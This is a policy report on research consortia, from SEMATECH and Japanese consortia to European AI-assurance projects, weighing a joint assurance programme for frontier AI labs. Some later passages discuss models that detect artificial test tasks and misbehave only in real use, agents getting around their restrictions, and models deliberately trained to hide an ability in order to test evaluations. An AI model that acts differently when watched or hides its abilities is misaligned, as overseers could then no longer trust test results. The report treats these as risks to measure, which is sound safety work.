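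To find out which effect was larger, they collected the accounts of 71 American companies classified as chipmakers, including six SEMATECH members, for the years 1970 to 1993. They then estimated an equation of this form:

research share = *a* × membership + *b* × last year's research share + effects of company, year and company age

The research share is research spending as a percentage of sales. Membership is 1 in years when the company belonged to SEMATECH and 0 otherwise, so *a* measures how far members' research share departed from their own history and the industry's trend. The main estimates of *a* were between −1.0 and −1.8 percentage points. An estimate of −1.4 points means that members, whose combined sales were $20.7 billion in 1991, spent about $300 million less on research than they would have without SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the evidence favoured sharing.

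In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis and found it less solid. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making chips, two sets of results had swapped labels, and one reported fall of a full percentage point was actually a hundredth of a point. When they added 46 companies and five more years of data, the estimates became less stable. In the versions that gave large companies more weight, the estimated long-run fall in research spending ranged from about 2 to almost 9 per cent of sales, depending on which companies they included. The upper figure is hard to believe because members spent only about 11 per cent of sales on research.

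They also question what a fall in spending would prove, because sharing can raise spending too. Two companies may have product ideas that require the same preliminary studies. If neither can justify the full cost but each can afford half, sharing leads to two projects that would not otherwise have existed. This could easily happen in assurance, since a carmaker may develop an automated function only once it has an affordable way to show that the function is safe.

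Flamm and Wang consider only one piece of evidence certain, which is that SEMATECH's members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than before. Three dissatisfied members had already left, but the others evidently thought the work was worth the full price.

### What made Japanese consortia succeed

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared many more cases, about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the joint work, and compared them with the patents of similar companies that had not joined. Members gained a good deal in the simpler comparisons, but only about 5 per cent in a stricter one that allowed for lasting differences between companies.

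The study also measured how close members were to each other in technology, on a scale from 0 to 1. A company with 80 patents on cameras and 60 on radar is very close to one with 60 and 80:

(80 × 60 + 60 × 80) / (100 × 100) = 0.96

Each 100 is the size of one company's portfolio, √(80² + 60²). Two companies with no fields in common would score 0. Rivalry was the share of a company's product markets in which it competed with another member.

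Consortia of technologically close companies did better in all the main tests, probably because such companies can learn more from each other. Rivalry tended to make results worse, though this effect was not statistically significant in the strictest test. Theory predicts such an effect because when all competitors cut their costs together, the savings go to customers as lower prices. Consortia also did better when research managers described the work as basic, but survey data on this covered only about a third of the consortia. Budget size made little measurable difference, which may partly reflect poor data on spending.

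The timing of patents suggests that members held back ideas. Their lead in patenting shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when many of the consortia were ending, and then grew again. Patents from the joint research often belonged to the consortium, so Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies waited until they could patent in their own names.

### Consortia and influence on standards

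A company can profit from a patent on its own, but an assurance method needs others' acceptance, which often means getting it into a standard. In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Leiponen (2008) examined the committees that write specifications for mobile phone networks. Companies that took part in industry consortia contributed more to new specifications, and the contacts they made there helped them with requests to change specifications in progress. Leiponen used a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian companies as natural experiments, which makes it less likely that the results simply reflect the most active companies joining everything.

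*R&D collaboration, social coordination, and standardization* (2024) covers 508 companies in the Chinese car industry between 1987 and 2010 and also finds that those with stronger ties to research partners were more likely to set standards. *Impact of a Standard Cooperation Network on Technological Standardization Capability* (Hu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) finds that makers of communication equipment benefited similarly from a central place in the network of companies writing standards.

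But companies also join committees for the contacts. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that companies choose which committees to support partly to improve their position in the network. A seat on a committee is therefore weak evidence that the company had a research result to contribute.

Whether a consortium helps also depends on what its members hope to earn. Baron, Ménière and Pohlmann (2014), in *Standards, consortia, and innovation*, found that innovation generally rose after a company joined a consortium. The effect was much weaker, or even negative, when companies were mainly competing to get their own patented technology into the standard. Consortia worked better when companies all wanted the research but none wanted to pay for it. Assurance mostly has this second problem, since few companies could charge royalties for a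 method of counting the pedestrians a system fails to detect. Toolmakers and certifiers are the exception, because a standard that requires their product or service brings them customers.

### The AI consortia side by side

If AI assurance consortia behave like these earlier ones, members will probably keep paying for useful results after the subsidy ends, and they will probably gain influence in standards committees. Groups whose members work on similar technology will probably learn more from each other than groups with mixed technologies, and groups of fierce rivals will probably do somewhat worse.

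| Case | Public share of cost | Rivalry among members | Access to results | Main outputs | Regulator's role | Resulting standard | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS | 47% | High: five carmakers | Method public, scenario database shared by partners | Scenario tests, six-layer model | Ministries on advisory board | Possible influence on ISO 34501–34505 | Others use the six-layer model |
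| KI Absicherung | 47% | High: four carmakers, five suppliers | Set separately for each result | Artificial images, detectors, safety argument | No approval authority | Partners helped write ISO/PAS 8800 | Valeo planned to use results from 2025 |
| safe.trAIn | Public grant, share not given | Low: one train maker | Specifications published | Safety case method, virtual test field | No approval authority | Two DIN specifications | No approved train reported |
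| Aviation committee | No research grant | Mixed: whole industry | Draft open to consultation | Development process for machine learning | Authorities are members | ED-324 / ARP6983, in draft | EASA's proposed rules refer to the draft |
| Confiance.ai | State and companies, split not given | Low: mostly different markets | Largely open source | Guidelines and software tools | None reported | Contributions claimed, no clause named | Thales's own method draws on it |
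| CHAI | Mainly private | High: vendors and hospitals | Guidance public, some benefits for members | Guide, model card, playbooks | Two officials on board until 2024 | Joint Commission certificate | One certified hospital group |
| Veritas and MindForge | Not given | High: banks and insurers | Toolkit and handbooks public | Fairness tests, risk guidance | Convened by the regulator | Unclear influence on MAS guidelines | Pilots planned in 2022 |
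| Frontier Model Forum | No public grant reported | High: six AI developers | Briefs public, warnings for members | Testing advice, threat exchange | None in governance | None | Members report fixes without figures |

Unlike SEMATECH, the German car projects have not had to continue without public money, because their successors also received it. Nobody knows whether the carmakers would pay the full cost. Confiance.ai's successor association comes closest to testing this, but it does not say how much of its income is public. CHAI and the Frontier Model Forum are funded mainly by private money, but their work is much cheaper, so their survival doesn't show that companies would fund thousands of labelled images and several years of experiments.

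The cases give more support to the prediction about similar technology. The partners in KI Absicherung shared a focus on pedestrian detection, so Valeo could test Bosch's autoencoder. The banks in Veritas worked on separate problems and could not check each other's work in this way.

Low rivalry among a consortium's members seems to make the research easier and adoption harder. Renault's weld photographs showed that a company can share real data more easily when no direct rival is involved, as the Japanese study would predict. But that study measured success by patents, which a company can use whether or not its rivals agree. A common assurance method needs rivals to agree on it, and a consortium with little rivalry includes few of them.

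Public money doesn't explain which projects produced standards. PEGASUS and KI Absicherung received the same share of public funding, and neither can show that it wrote a clause in any standard, while the aviation committee has a nearly complete standard and no research grant. Public money does seem to pay for experiments. The projects with large budgets built shared data, simulators and test tools, which CHAI and the Forum did not. The aviation committee could work without a grant partly because it used research that others had funded.

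The last column has the weakest evidence in every row. Some entries show that engineers found a vocabulary or a method useful, but none shows that a consortium's method made a product safer or led an authority to approve one. Eight cases chosen because they are well known also can't support the kind of statistical conclusion that 145 Japanese consortia can.

### Why thresholds are harder than vocabulary

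The consortia agreed fairly easily on how to describe things, but rarely on acceptance criteria. PEGASUS agreed on six layers, KI Absicherung on a label format and safety case patterns, safe.trAIn on two specifications, and CHAI on a model card. But PEGASUS gave up on a single safety number, KI Absicherung never specified how much a bright image may raise the miss rate, and the Frontier Model Forum's members still have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help to an attacker.

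This is partly because a format burdens every member about equally and a threshold does not. If three carmakers use different names for the same kind of junction, all three gain from choosing one name, and it hardly matters whose. But if their detectors miss 2, 4 and 7 pedestrians per 1,000, a limit of 5 would keep the third company off the market. A limit of 8 would let all three sell but give buyers no reason to prefer the best detector. A group that needs everyone's consent will probably choose 8 or leave the number blank.

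Conflicting interests can't be the whole explanation, though. safe.trAIn had only one train maker and still left its thresholds as symbols rather than numbers, and MAS, which could have imposed a figure, did not say how large a gap between groups of borrowers is acceptable. In both cases the right number depends on the use. A track detector's permitted error rate depends on what the rest of the train can compensate for, and a fair lending gap depends on what caused it. Setting a number also means deciding how much risk the public should bear, which a group of engineers has no mandate to do. Aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours came from interpreting the authorities' rules and predates the AI committee.

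Japan's carmakers and MLCommons are exceptions. The carmakers proposed a criterion based on a careful human driver, and MLCommons set an absolute limit for its top grade. The MLCommons limit is easier to agree on because a chatbot that misses it only gets a lower grade. Consortia may therefore find it easier to start with thresholds for grades, or with a comparison to current practice, than with a limit that determines who may sell.

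### A shared test object and a standards body

Having something to test together appears to matter a good deal. KI Absicherung, whose partners ran each other's networks on the same images, also published the most useful negative results. Confiance.ai's welds gave outside teams a real industrial problem to compete on, and their entries could be ranked. CHAI's playbooks and the Forum's briefs may be sensible, but their members have no shared test case that could show where the advice fails.

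Having a standards body as a member helps a consortium publish its results in a form that others can cite. safe.trAIn, which had DIN as a partner, produced two such documents, while KI Absicherung, which had no standards body, produced none. The comparison somewhat favors safe.trAIn because its documents dealt with easier subjects. Still, DIN's staff already knew which gaps a new document could fill and how to fill them, whereas engineers from a carmaker would have had to learn this.

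safe.trAIn had both advantages and still produced no threshold that an authority had accepted. For that it would have needed the authority.

### Objections to the model

Incumbents write rules that suit them, and SEMATECH's fees show how this can happen without bad intent. A chipmaker with sales of $20 million would have paid the $1 million minimum, which was 5 per cent of its sales, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 per cent. Small companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year. In AI assurance, a large company might favour a process too expensive for a start-up to follow, or a test that its own product already passes.

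The usual remedy is open membership. Fiedler, Larrain and Prüfer (2023) argue that standards organisations avoid monopolisation because members vote on which technology to include, and membership is usually open to any company that pays the fee. Leiponen adds that fees must not shut out small companies. Open membership and affordable fees help, but only partly, because a start-up with one vote and no spare engineers will not draft much of the text. Publishing the reasons and test data behind a rule would help more, because an excluded company could then show that a cheaper method works equally well.

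**Confidentiality clauses restrict access to results.** SEMATECH at first reserved its knowledge for members for two years and barred equipment makers from selling jointly developed machines to non-members for one year. It dropped both rules after non-members and the equipment makers objected strongly, but members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months early.

A short head start of this kind gives companies a reason to join without permanently withholding the results from outsiders. KI Absicherung instead negotiated access result by result, and outsiders still can't easily obtain the complete data and code. A release date fixed in the grant agreement would be simpler, but it would not suit everything. Valeo's lidar model was its own property, and a list of working jailbreaks should never become public. The Japanese patents also suggest that members may save their best ideas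 until the joint project is over.

Public money may replace private spending. If a carmaker would have developed the same test anyway, a grant only moves the bill to taxpayers. The estimates of lower research spending under SEMATECH are often read this way, but lower spending is a good result if five companies have stopped paying for the same experiment. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997) found that frequent participation in consortia raised companies' own research spending and productivity, which is evidence against public money simply replacing private spending.

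The German car projects required companies to cover part of the cost, and Valeo put in more hours than its grant paid for. That makes it less likely that the grants only replaced money the companies would have spent anyway, but it doesn't rule it out, because a company can count work it had already planned as its contribution. A ministry could check by asking applicants for their existing research plans before it awards the money, then comparing the plans with what the companies later spent.

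**Participants report their own success.** Most of what is known about these projects comes from final reports, press releases and talks by people who ran them and had obvious reasons to sound positive. Nagel, for example, reports that KI Absicherung met every milestone despite its faulty labels. The evidence on SEMATECH has the same problem. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and former members how the consortium had affected their research spending, only five replied.

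The reports are still worth reading, especially where they admit weaknesses in their authors' own work. Valeo wrote that its shortcut for training networks underestimated the role of chance, and Bosch admitted that PEGASUS could not guarantee a complete catalogue of scenarios. Neither company had anything to gain from saying so. Claims of influence deserve much less trust, and almost nobody outside the projects has checked them.

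### What an independent evaluation would need

Economists could study SEMATECH and the Japanese consortia without the members' help because company accounts and patents are public. Assurance methods leave no such record, so an evaluator would need the consortium's data and code, and the partners' contributions to standards committees. Neither the consortium nor the ministry's programme office should choose the evaluator in the hope of a favourable verdict.

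The harder requirement is a comparison. An evaluator could give the same detectors, with known weaknesses planted in them, to teams at companies that had not taken part. Half the teams would use the consortium's method and half their usual one, and the evaluator would count the weaknesses each team found and the hours it took. If teams using the method found seven of ten weaknesses and the others found six, a ministry could ask whether the difference was worth €41 million. A slower study could follow members and non-members through vehicle approval, recording any delays, rejected evidence and faults found after sale. It would have to run for years, since the Japanese study followed patents for up to 15 years.

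No evaluation of this kind appears to exist for any of the eight cases. The French Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) covers the whole national AI strategy, so it is too broad to show whether Confiance.ai's tools find more defects than a manufacturer's own. Safe AI Engineering runs until February 2028, so its partners could still set aside test data and recruit outside teams before they finish the method.

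## Whether a joint programme would work for frontier labs

In a joint programme modelled on the German one, a government and the frontier labs would share the cost of developing assurance methods. The labs would test the methods on the same object, such as an AI model that none of them sells, and regulators would see the results. Each lab would still build its own models and decide when to release them.

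Existing proposals contain only parts of this idea. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* comes closest. It describes a joint project that would start by writing national safety protocols, with tiers of risk like those for biological laboratories. Companies could carry on with low-risk work, but for medium-risk work they would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept safety tests and outside audits. The project would therefore restrict companies' own research, which KI Absicherung never had the power to do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project that builds the most capable AI itself, under a board that limits how far AI may speed up the research. Because this project would replace rival developers, they would not need to agree on a method.

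Most of the recent opposition concerns a different request, for an exemption from competition law that would let labs slow development together. That opposition is still relevant because a joint programme would involve the same companies and raise many of the same suspicions.

### Something to test together

The German partners had a bounded task, pedestrian detection. An image either contained a pedestrian or it didn't, and the operational design domain (ODD) limited the streets, weather and speeds. A general-purpose model has no such limits. It writes poems, repairs software and answers questions about viruses, and users keep finding new uses after its release. An assurance case must specify a use and an environment, so the labs could not write a single case covering everything a model does.

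Frontier labs could write an operational design domain (ODD) for a narrow use. For example, they might share an openly available model that repairs software on a sealed computer. Its ODD would list the programming languages, the tools the model may use, the longest permitted task and the files it may change. The labs might then claim that the model tries to get around its restrictions in at most one of 10,000 tasks. As with the pedestrian detector at the start, about 30,000 independent tasks without such an attempt would support this claim with 95 per cent confidence.

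The calculation is valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A pedestrian detector can't recognise a test track and change its behaviour, but a language model may pick up clues that a task is artificial. If it misbehaves only when it finds no such clues, 30,000 tests without a failure provide almost no evidence about how it will behave in real use. The partners would have to deal with this problem early, because nearly all their other evidence would depend on solving it.

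Each lab would also have to show that a method developed on the open model works on its own more capable models. A good result for software repair would not carry over to biological weapons, so the programme would need several common objects, each with its own ODD.

### A three-year project in a fast-moving field

METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Over *m* months it would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) if the trend held:

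| Months | What the German partners or ISO had done by then | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | KI Absicherung: first detectors due | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 18 | KI Absicherung: first versions of all methods due | 5 | 32 times |
| 36 | KI Absicherung: end of project | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| 39 | ISO/PAS 8800: published | 10.8 | about 1,800 times |

METR estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. Ten doublings would extend that to about 14 years of full-time work. The trend may well not last that long, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so a longer horizon does not mean proportionally greater danger. But a plan written at the start of a 36-month project would probably be out of date well before the end.

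The Manhattan Project proposal has already aged in this way. Its example of medium-risk research is developing models "incrementally more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March 2023. The leading labs surpassed that level long ago. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar complaint about politics, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

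A set of test questions may become too easy within months, while a procedure for checking whether test questions measure the right thing could last for years. The programme could therefore concentrate on such procedures and renew its tests about every six months. AI agents might also run many experiments like Valeo's test of the autoencoder, although people would still have to check the results.

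A slower pace of development would help too. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "an extra year or two", if labs used it for alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But competition law makes it risky for the labs to agree on such a delay among themselves.

### What a government could offer instead of money

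KI Absicherung received a grant of €19.2 million over three years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic has had two consecutive profitable quarters and is preparing to go public. A grant of that size would hardly change what such a company does. Irwin and Klenow's objection to subsidising cost sharing also applies.

Public money would be better spent paying universities, small developers and independent evaluators to take part. An evaluator who depends on the labs for income may hesitate to report a bad result.

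Governments can offer other things that the labs want. Their security agencies may know which attackers are active, or at which step novices usually fail when making a weapon, and could tell the labs whether a test covers the right skills. A government can also reduce the legal risk of working together. Official recognition of the common method would probably be the most useful. If a regulator accepts evidence produced with that method, a lab knows in advance what to prepare, as Singapore's banks did when MAS convened Veritas. The ministry that funded KI Absicherung could not promise this, because it was not responsible for approving cars.

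A regulator should not promise to accept whatever method the project produces, because the labs would then have a reason to agree on an undemanding one. It could instead publish its criteria beforehand and judge the finished method against them.

### Secret findings

Regulators need to see the test results, but some results are dangerous to publish. For example, a good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent contains a list of the difficult steps. Other results are commercially sensitive. If a lab reports that its unreleased model can do most of a researcher's job, its rivals learn how far ahead the lab is.

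Anthropic and OpenAI left unreleased models out of their joint tests in 2025, which the International Center for Law & Economics cites as a sign that uncertainty about competition law limits such work. That is possible, but commercial secrecy is at least as good an explanation.

The partners could sort their results by how dangerous they are as well as by who owns them. They would publish the methods and their error rates, show test questions and individual scores to regulators and approved evaluators, and give working attacks only to people who need them to fix a model. A public institute could also run a test inside each lab and leave with only the scores, much as BeeKeeperAI lets vendors test heart failure models on patient records.

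But Valeo found the weakness in Bosch's autoencoder because it could experiment with the method itself. A programme that hides too much would lose this benefit, so the common object should have as few secrets as possible, which is another reason to use an open model. Labs could then find a method's flaws together before anyone applies it to a secret model.

### What competition law allows

Anthropic has said that clearer rules "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing, information sharing and resource pooling even when they are clearly beneficial. Antitrust law treats joint research more favourably than most other agreements between rivals.

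US courts condemn some agreements outright, such as agreements to fix prices. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing harm to competition against benefits to it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, puts joint research in this second group. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days, anyone who successfully sues over the research can recover only actual damages, not the usual triple damages.

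The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research data. It does not cover exchanging sales plans that the research doesn't require, or agreeing on how members market their products. An agreement to hold back a new model for six months would therefore fall outside it. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement of roughly this kind. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the allegation that they coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

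A safety motive is a weak defence in such a case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for using technical meetings to agree with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. All three were also partners in PEGASUS. The Commission did accept their cooperation on a standard filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, labs can probably agree on how to measure a model's safety, but they should not agree to make their models no safer than the measurement requires.

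The EU also has an exemption for joint research, renewed in 2023. For competitors, it applies automatically only if their combined share of the relevant market is at most 25 per cent. All partners must have full access to the final results, and they can't limit each other's output or sales. If the relevant market is advanced AI models, the leading labs' combined share would probably exceed 25 per cent. They could still work together, but would have to assess for themselves whether the benefits justify any restriction of competition.

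In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which companies had relied on, and they have not replaced them. According to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, the agencies said the guidelines failed to address technologies such as AI. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into possible new guidance. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists information and data sharing among the inquiry's subjects. The agencies extended the deadline for public comment to 21 May, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). In response to the inquiry, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked specifically for guidance on AI safety and security.

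The labs' later request for an antitrust exemption went much further. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also mostly opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Felstead also thinks policymakers already have the tools they need (*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026), and the lawyer Evan Miller takes a similar view (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

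For a project that only develops and tests methods, a business review letter and a notification under the 1984 Act would probably be enough. The letter would not stop customers from suing, but the notification would limit what they could win.

### Who would require the methods

A method needs someone who insists on it, or labs can ignore results they don't like. Several American plans could create that demand:

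| Source | What developers would have to do | Status in early December 2026 | Method this would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Set up internal controls, hire outside auditors, involve the board | Voluntary, six companies | Criteria that an auditor can check |
| Amodei's plan | Assess risks before training or internal use, pass outside tests, admit evaluators | Proposal | Assurance case template, validated tests |
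| FRONTIER Act | Undergo federal evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Bill | Comparable test results |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Bill | Agreed evidence for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Admit government evaluators, accept liability for a model's unintended actions | Discussion draft | Access rules, incident records |

The accord has the nearest deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that minimum standards for their controls and reviews by their boards are to follow in January. A joint programme could not be ready for the first audits, but it could help improve later ones.

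Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in strict rules for that business, but the question is a good one. A joint programme could give several auditors the same model with a known flaw and see which find it.

The accord may not create lasting demand. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

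*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) opposes stopping or pausing AI development but proposes legislation to control its pace, which would create more demand for shared assurance methods. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and that the government could block a model's training, internal use or release. Evaluators inside each lab would have roughly the access of an employee. A new model with "significantly greater capabilities" might have to wait before helping to build the next one. Somebody would have to decide how much greater is significant, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have not managed to do that for cyberattacks.

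*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. One political scientist told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation, while another thought some Republicans might now support safety laws.

Hashim and colleagues report that all three congressional proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months. That is five doublings at METR's rate, so Congress should avoid writing particular tests into the law. The delay would also give a joint programme time to prepare methods for the regulator. The advocacy group ARI proposes a similar system, with minimum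 federal standards for each developer's safety framework and independent checks on whether the developer follows it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that his "alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", though he was giving a personal opinion and named no company (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Critics of the administration share his suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf points out that Anthropic is proposing to slow down a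 race that it is winning.

Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution", because a single company that stops cooperating with the others can put the public at risk. He also points to steps Anthropic has taken alone, including delaying the training of its next model from November to January. These steps are some evidence of sincerity, although a market leader could accept a short delay in return for rules that hold back its rivals for years.

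The charge that a joint programme favours large labs is much weaker if the programme can't restrict anyone's products and publishes its methods. It would become serious if a law later required a method that only large labs could afford. To guard against this, the programme could pay a few small developers to apply each method to their own models and publish the hours and computing time this took. If a method takes too much of either, the partners would have to simplify it before a regulator recognises it.

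Small companies would also benefit from clearer law. The investor Andreessen Horowitz argues in its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) that legal uncertainty hurts startups most, because they can't afford a separate legal analysis for every collaboration. It wants clear safe harbours that depend partly on the members' market power. Under such a rule, a group of startups could share tests freely, while the largest labs would have to ask the Justice Department first.

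### Methods that suit joint work

Assurance case templates contain few secrets and should go out of date slowly. A lab that wants to show its model won't help a novice make a nerve agent might argue that the model lacks the ability, or that safeguards block the requests. A template would list the evidence each argument needs and the usual gaps in that evidence. For example, a low test score supports the first argument only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Each lab would fill in its own results, as Valeo did with its template for brittleness.

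Checking whether evaluations are valid would benefit even more from shared work, because it requires many specially prepared models. Suppose the partners take 40 small models, train 20 to hide an ability and leave the other 20 alone. Testers who don't know which is which then use an evaluation to look for the hidden ability. If they flag 18 of the 20 models trained to hide it, the detection rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. If they also flag 2 of the other 20, the false alarm rate is 10 per cent.

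Whether that accuracy is good enough depends on how common hidden abilities are. If one model in 50 has one, then among 1,000 models the test would flag 18 of the 20 with a hidden ability and 98 of the 980 without one, so about 84 per cent of the flagged models would have no hidden ability. A regulator could use such a test to choose models for closer examination, but should not block a release because of a single flag. The planted abilities may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and the partners would have to investigate that possibility separately.

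A common format for incident reports is perhaps the easiest place to start, because it would burden every lab about equally. A report could record the model and its version, the tools it had, the restriction it broke, the harm, and how long it took someone to notice. Amodei wants companies to disclose "serious incidents", but labs will probably disagree about what is serious. They could instead record every case in which an agent got around a restriction and let the regulator decide which ones matter.

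The labs should not set release thresholds in the same project, for the reasons that made thresholds so hard for other consortia to set. The programme can still help by measuring how accurate a test is near a proposed threshold.

### Three designs

| | Fixed-term project | Standing centre | Programme led by a public institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest example | KI Absicherung | SEMATECH | The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project |
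| Who sets the agenda | The partners, at the start | The centre's managers and paying members | The institute |
| Main advantage | Clear goals and a clear end to the spending | Keeps its staff, data and tools | Can protect secret findings and act without every lab's consent |
| Main weakness | The plan ages, and nobody has to maintain the results | Large members may steer it | Labs may refuse access, and a new government may change course |

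A fixed-term project is the easiest to set up, but three years is too long to follow a single plan. Shorter grants would ease that problem, but the partners would have to renegotiate confidentiality each time and might lose their data and experienced staff between grants.

A standing centre avoids these interruptions. The Institute for Progress proposed a design for one in chip research, the US National Semiconductor Technology Center. It recommended concentrating the facilities around one main campus so that the centre's leaders, rather than its industrial members, would control the agenda. Public money would keep the centre relatively independent for five years. Participation fees would then cover more of the joint work, and after a decade the centre could sell services directly. The plan relied on steady public support, but in 2025 the Commerce Department took back funding from Natcast,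 the organisation running the centre. An AI centre could start smaller because it would not need chip-making machines, but it would face the same political risk.

A programme led by a public institute seems the best fit for frontier labs. The institute could decide every six months which methods to continue, and its staff could see results that competing labs should not show each other. The labs would pay for their own engineers, and public money would fund evaluators and academic researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, which already has a mandate to support standards, could organise the labs' contributions. To avoid judging its own work, the institute should let a separate team or an outside body decide whether a method is good enough for a regulator to use.

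This design depends on the labs letting the institute try the methods on unreleased models, under an agreement that no company can cancel just before a test that might embarrass it. Without that access, the institute could develop methods on open models but would not know whether they work on the models that matter most.
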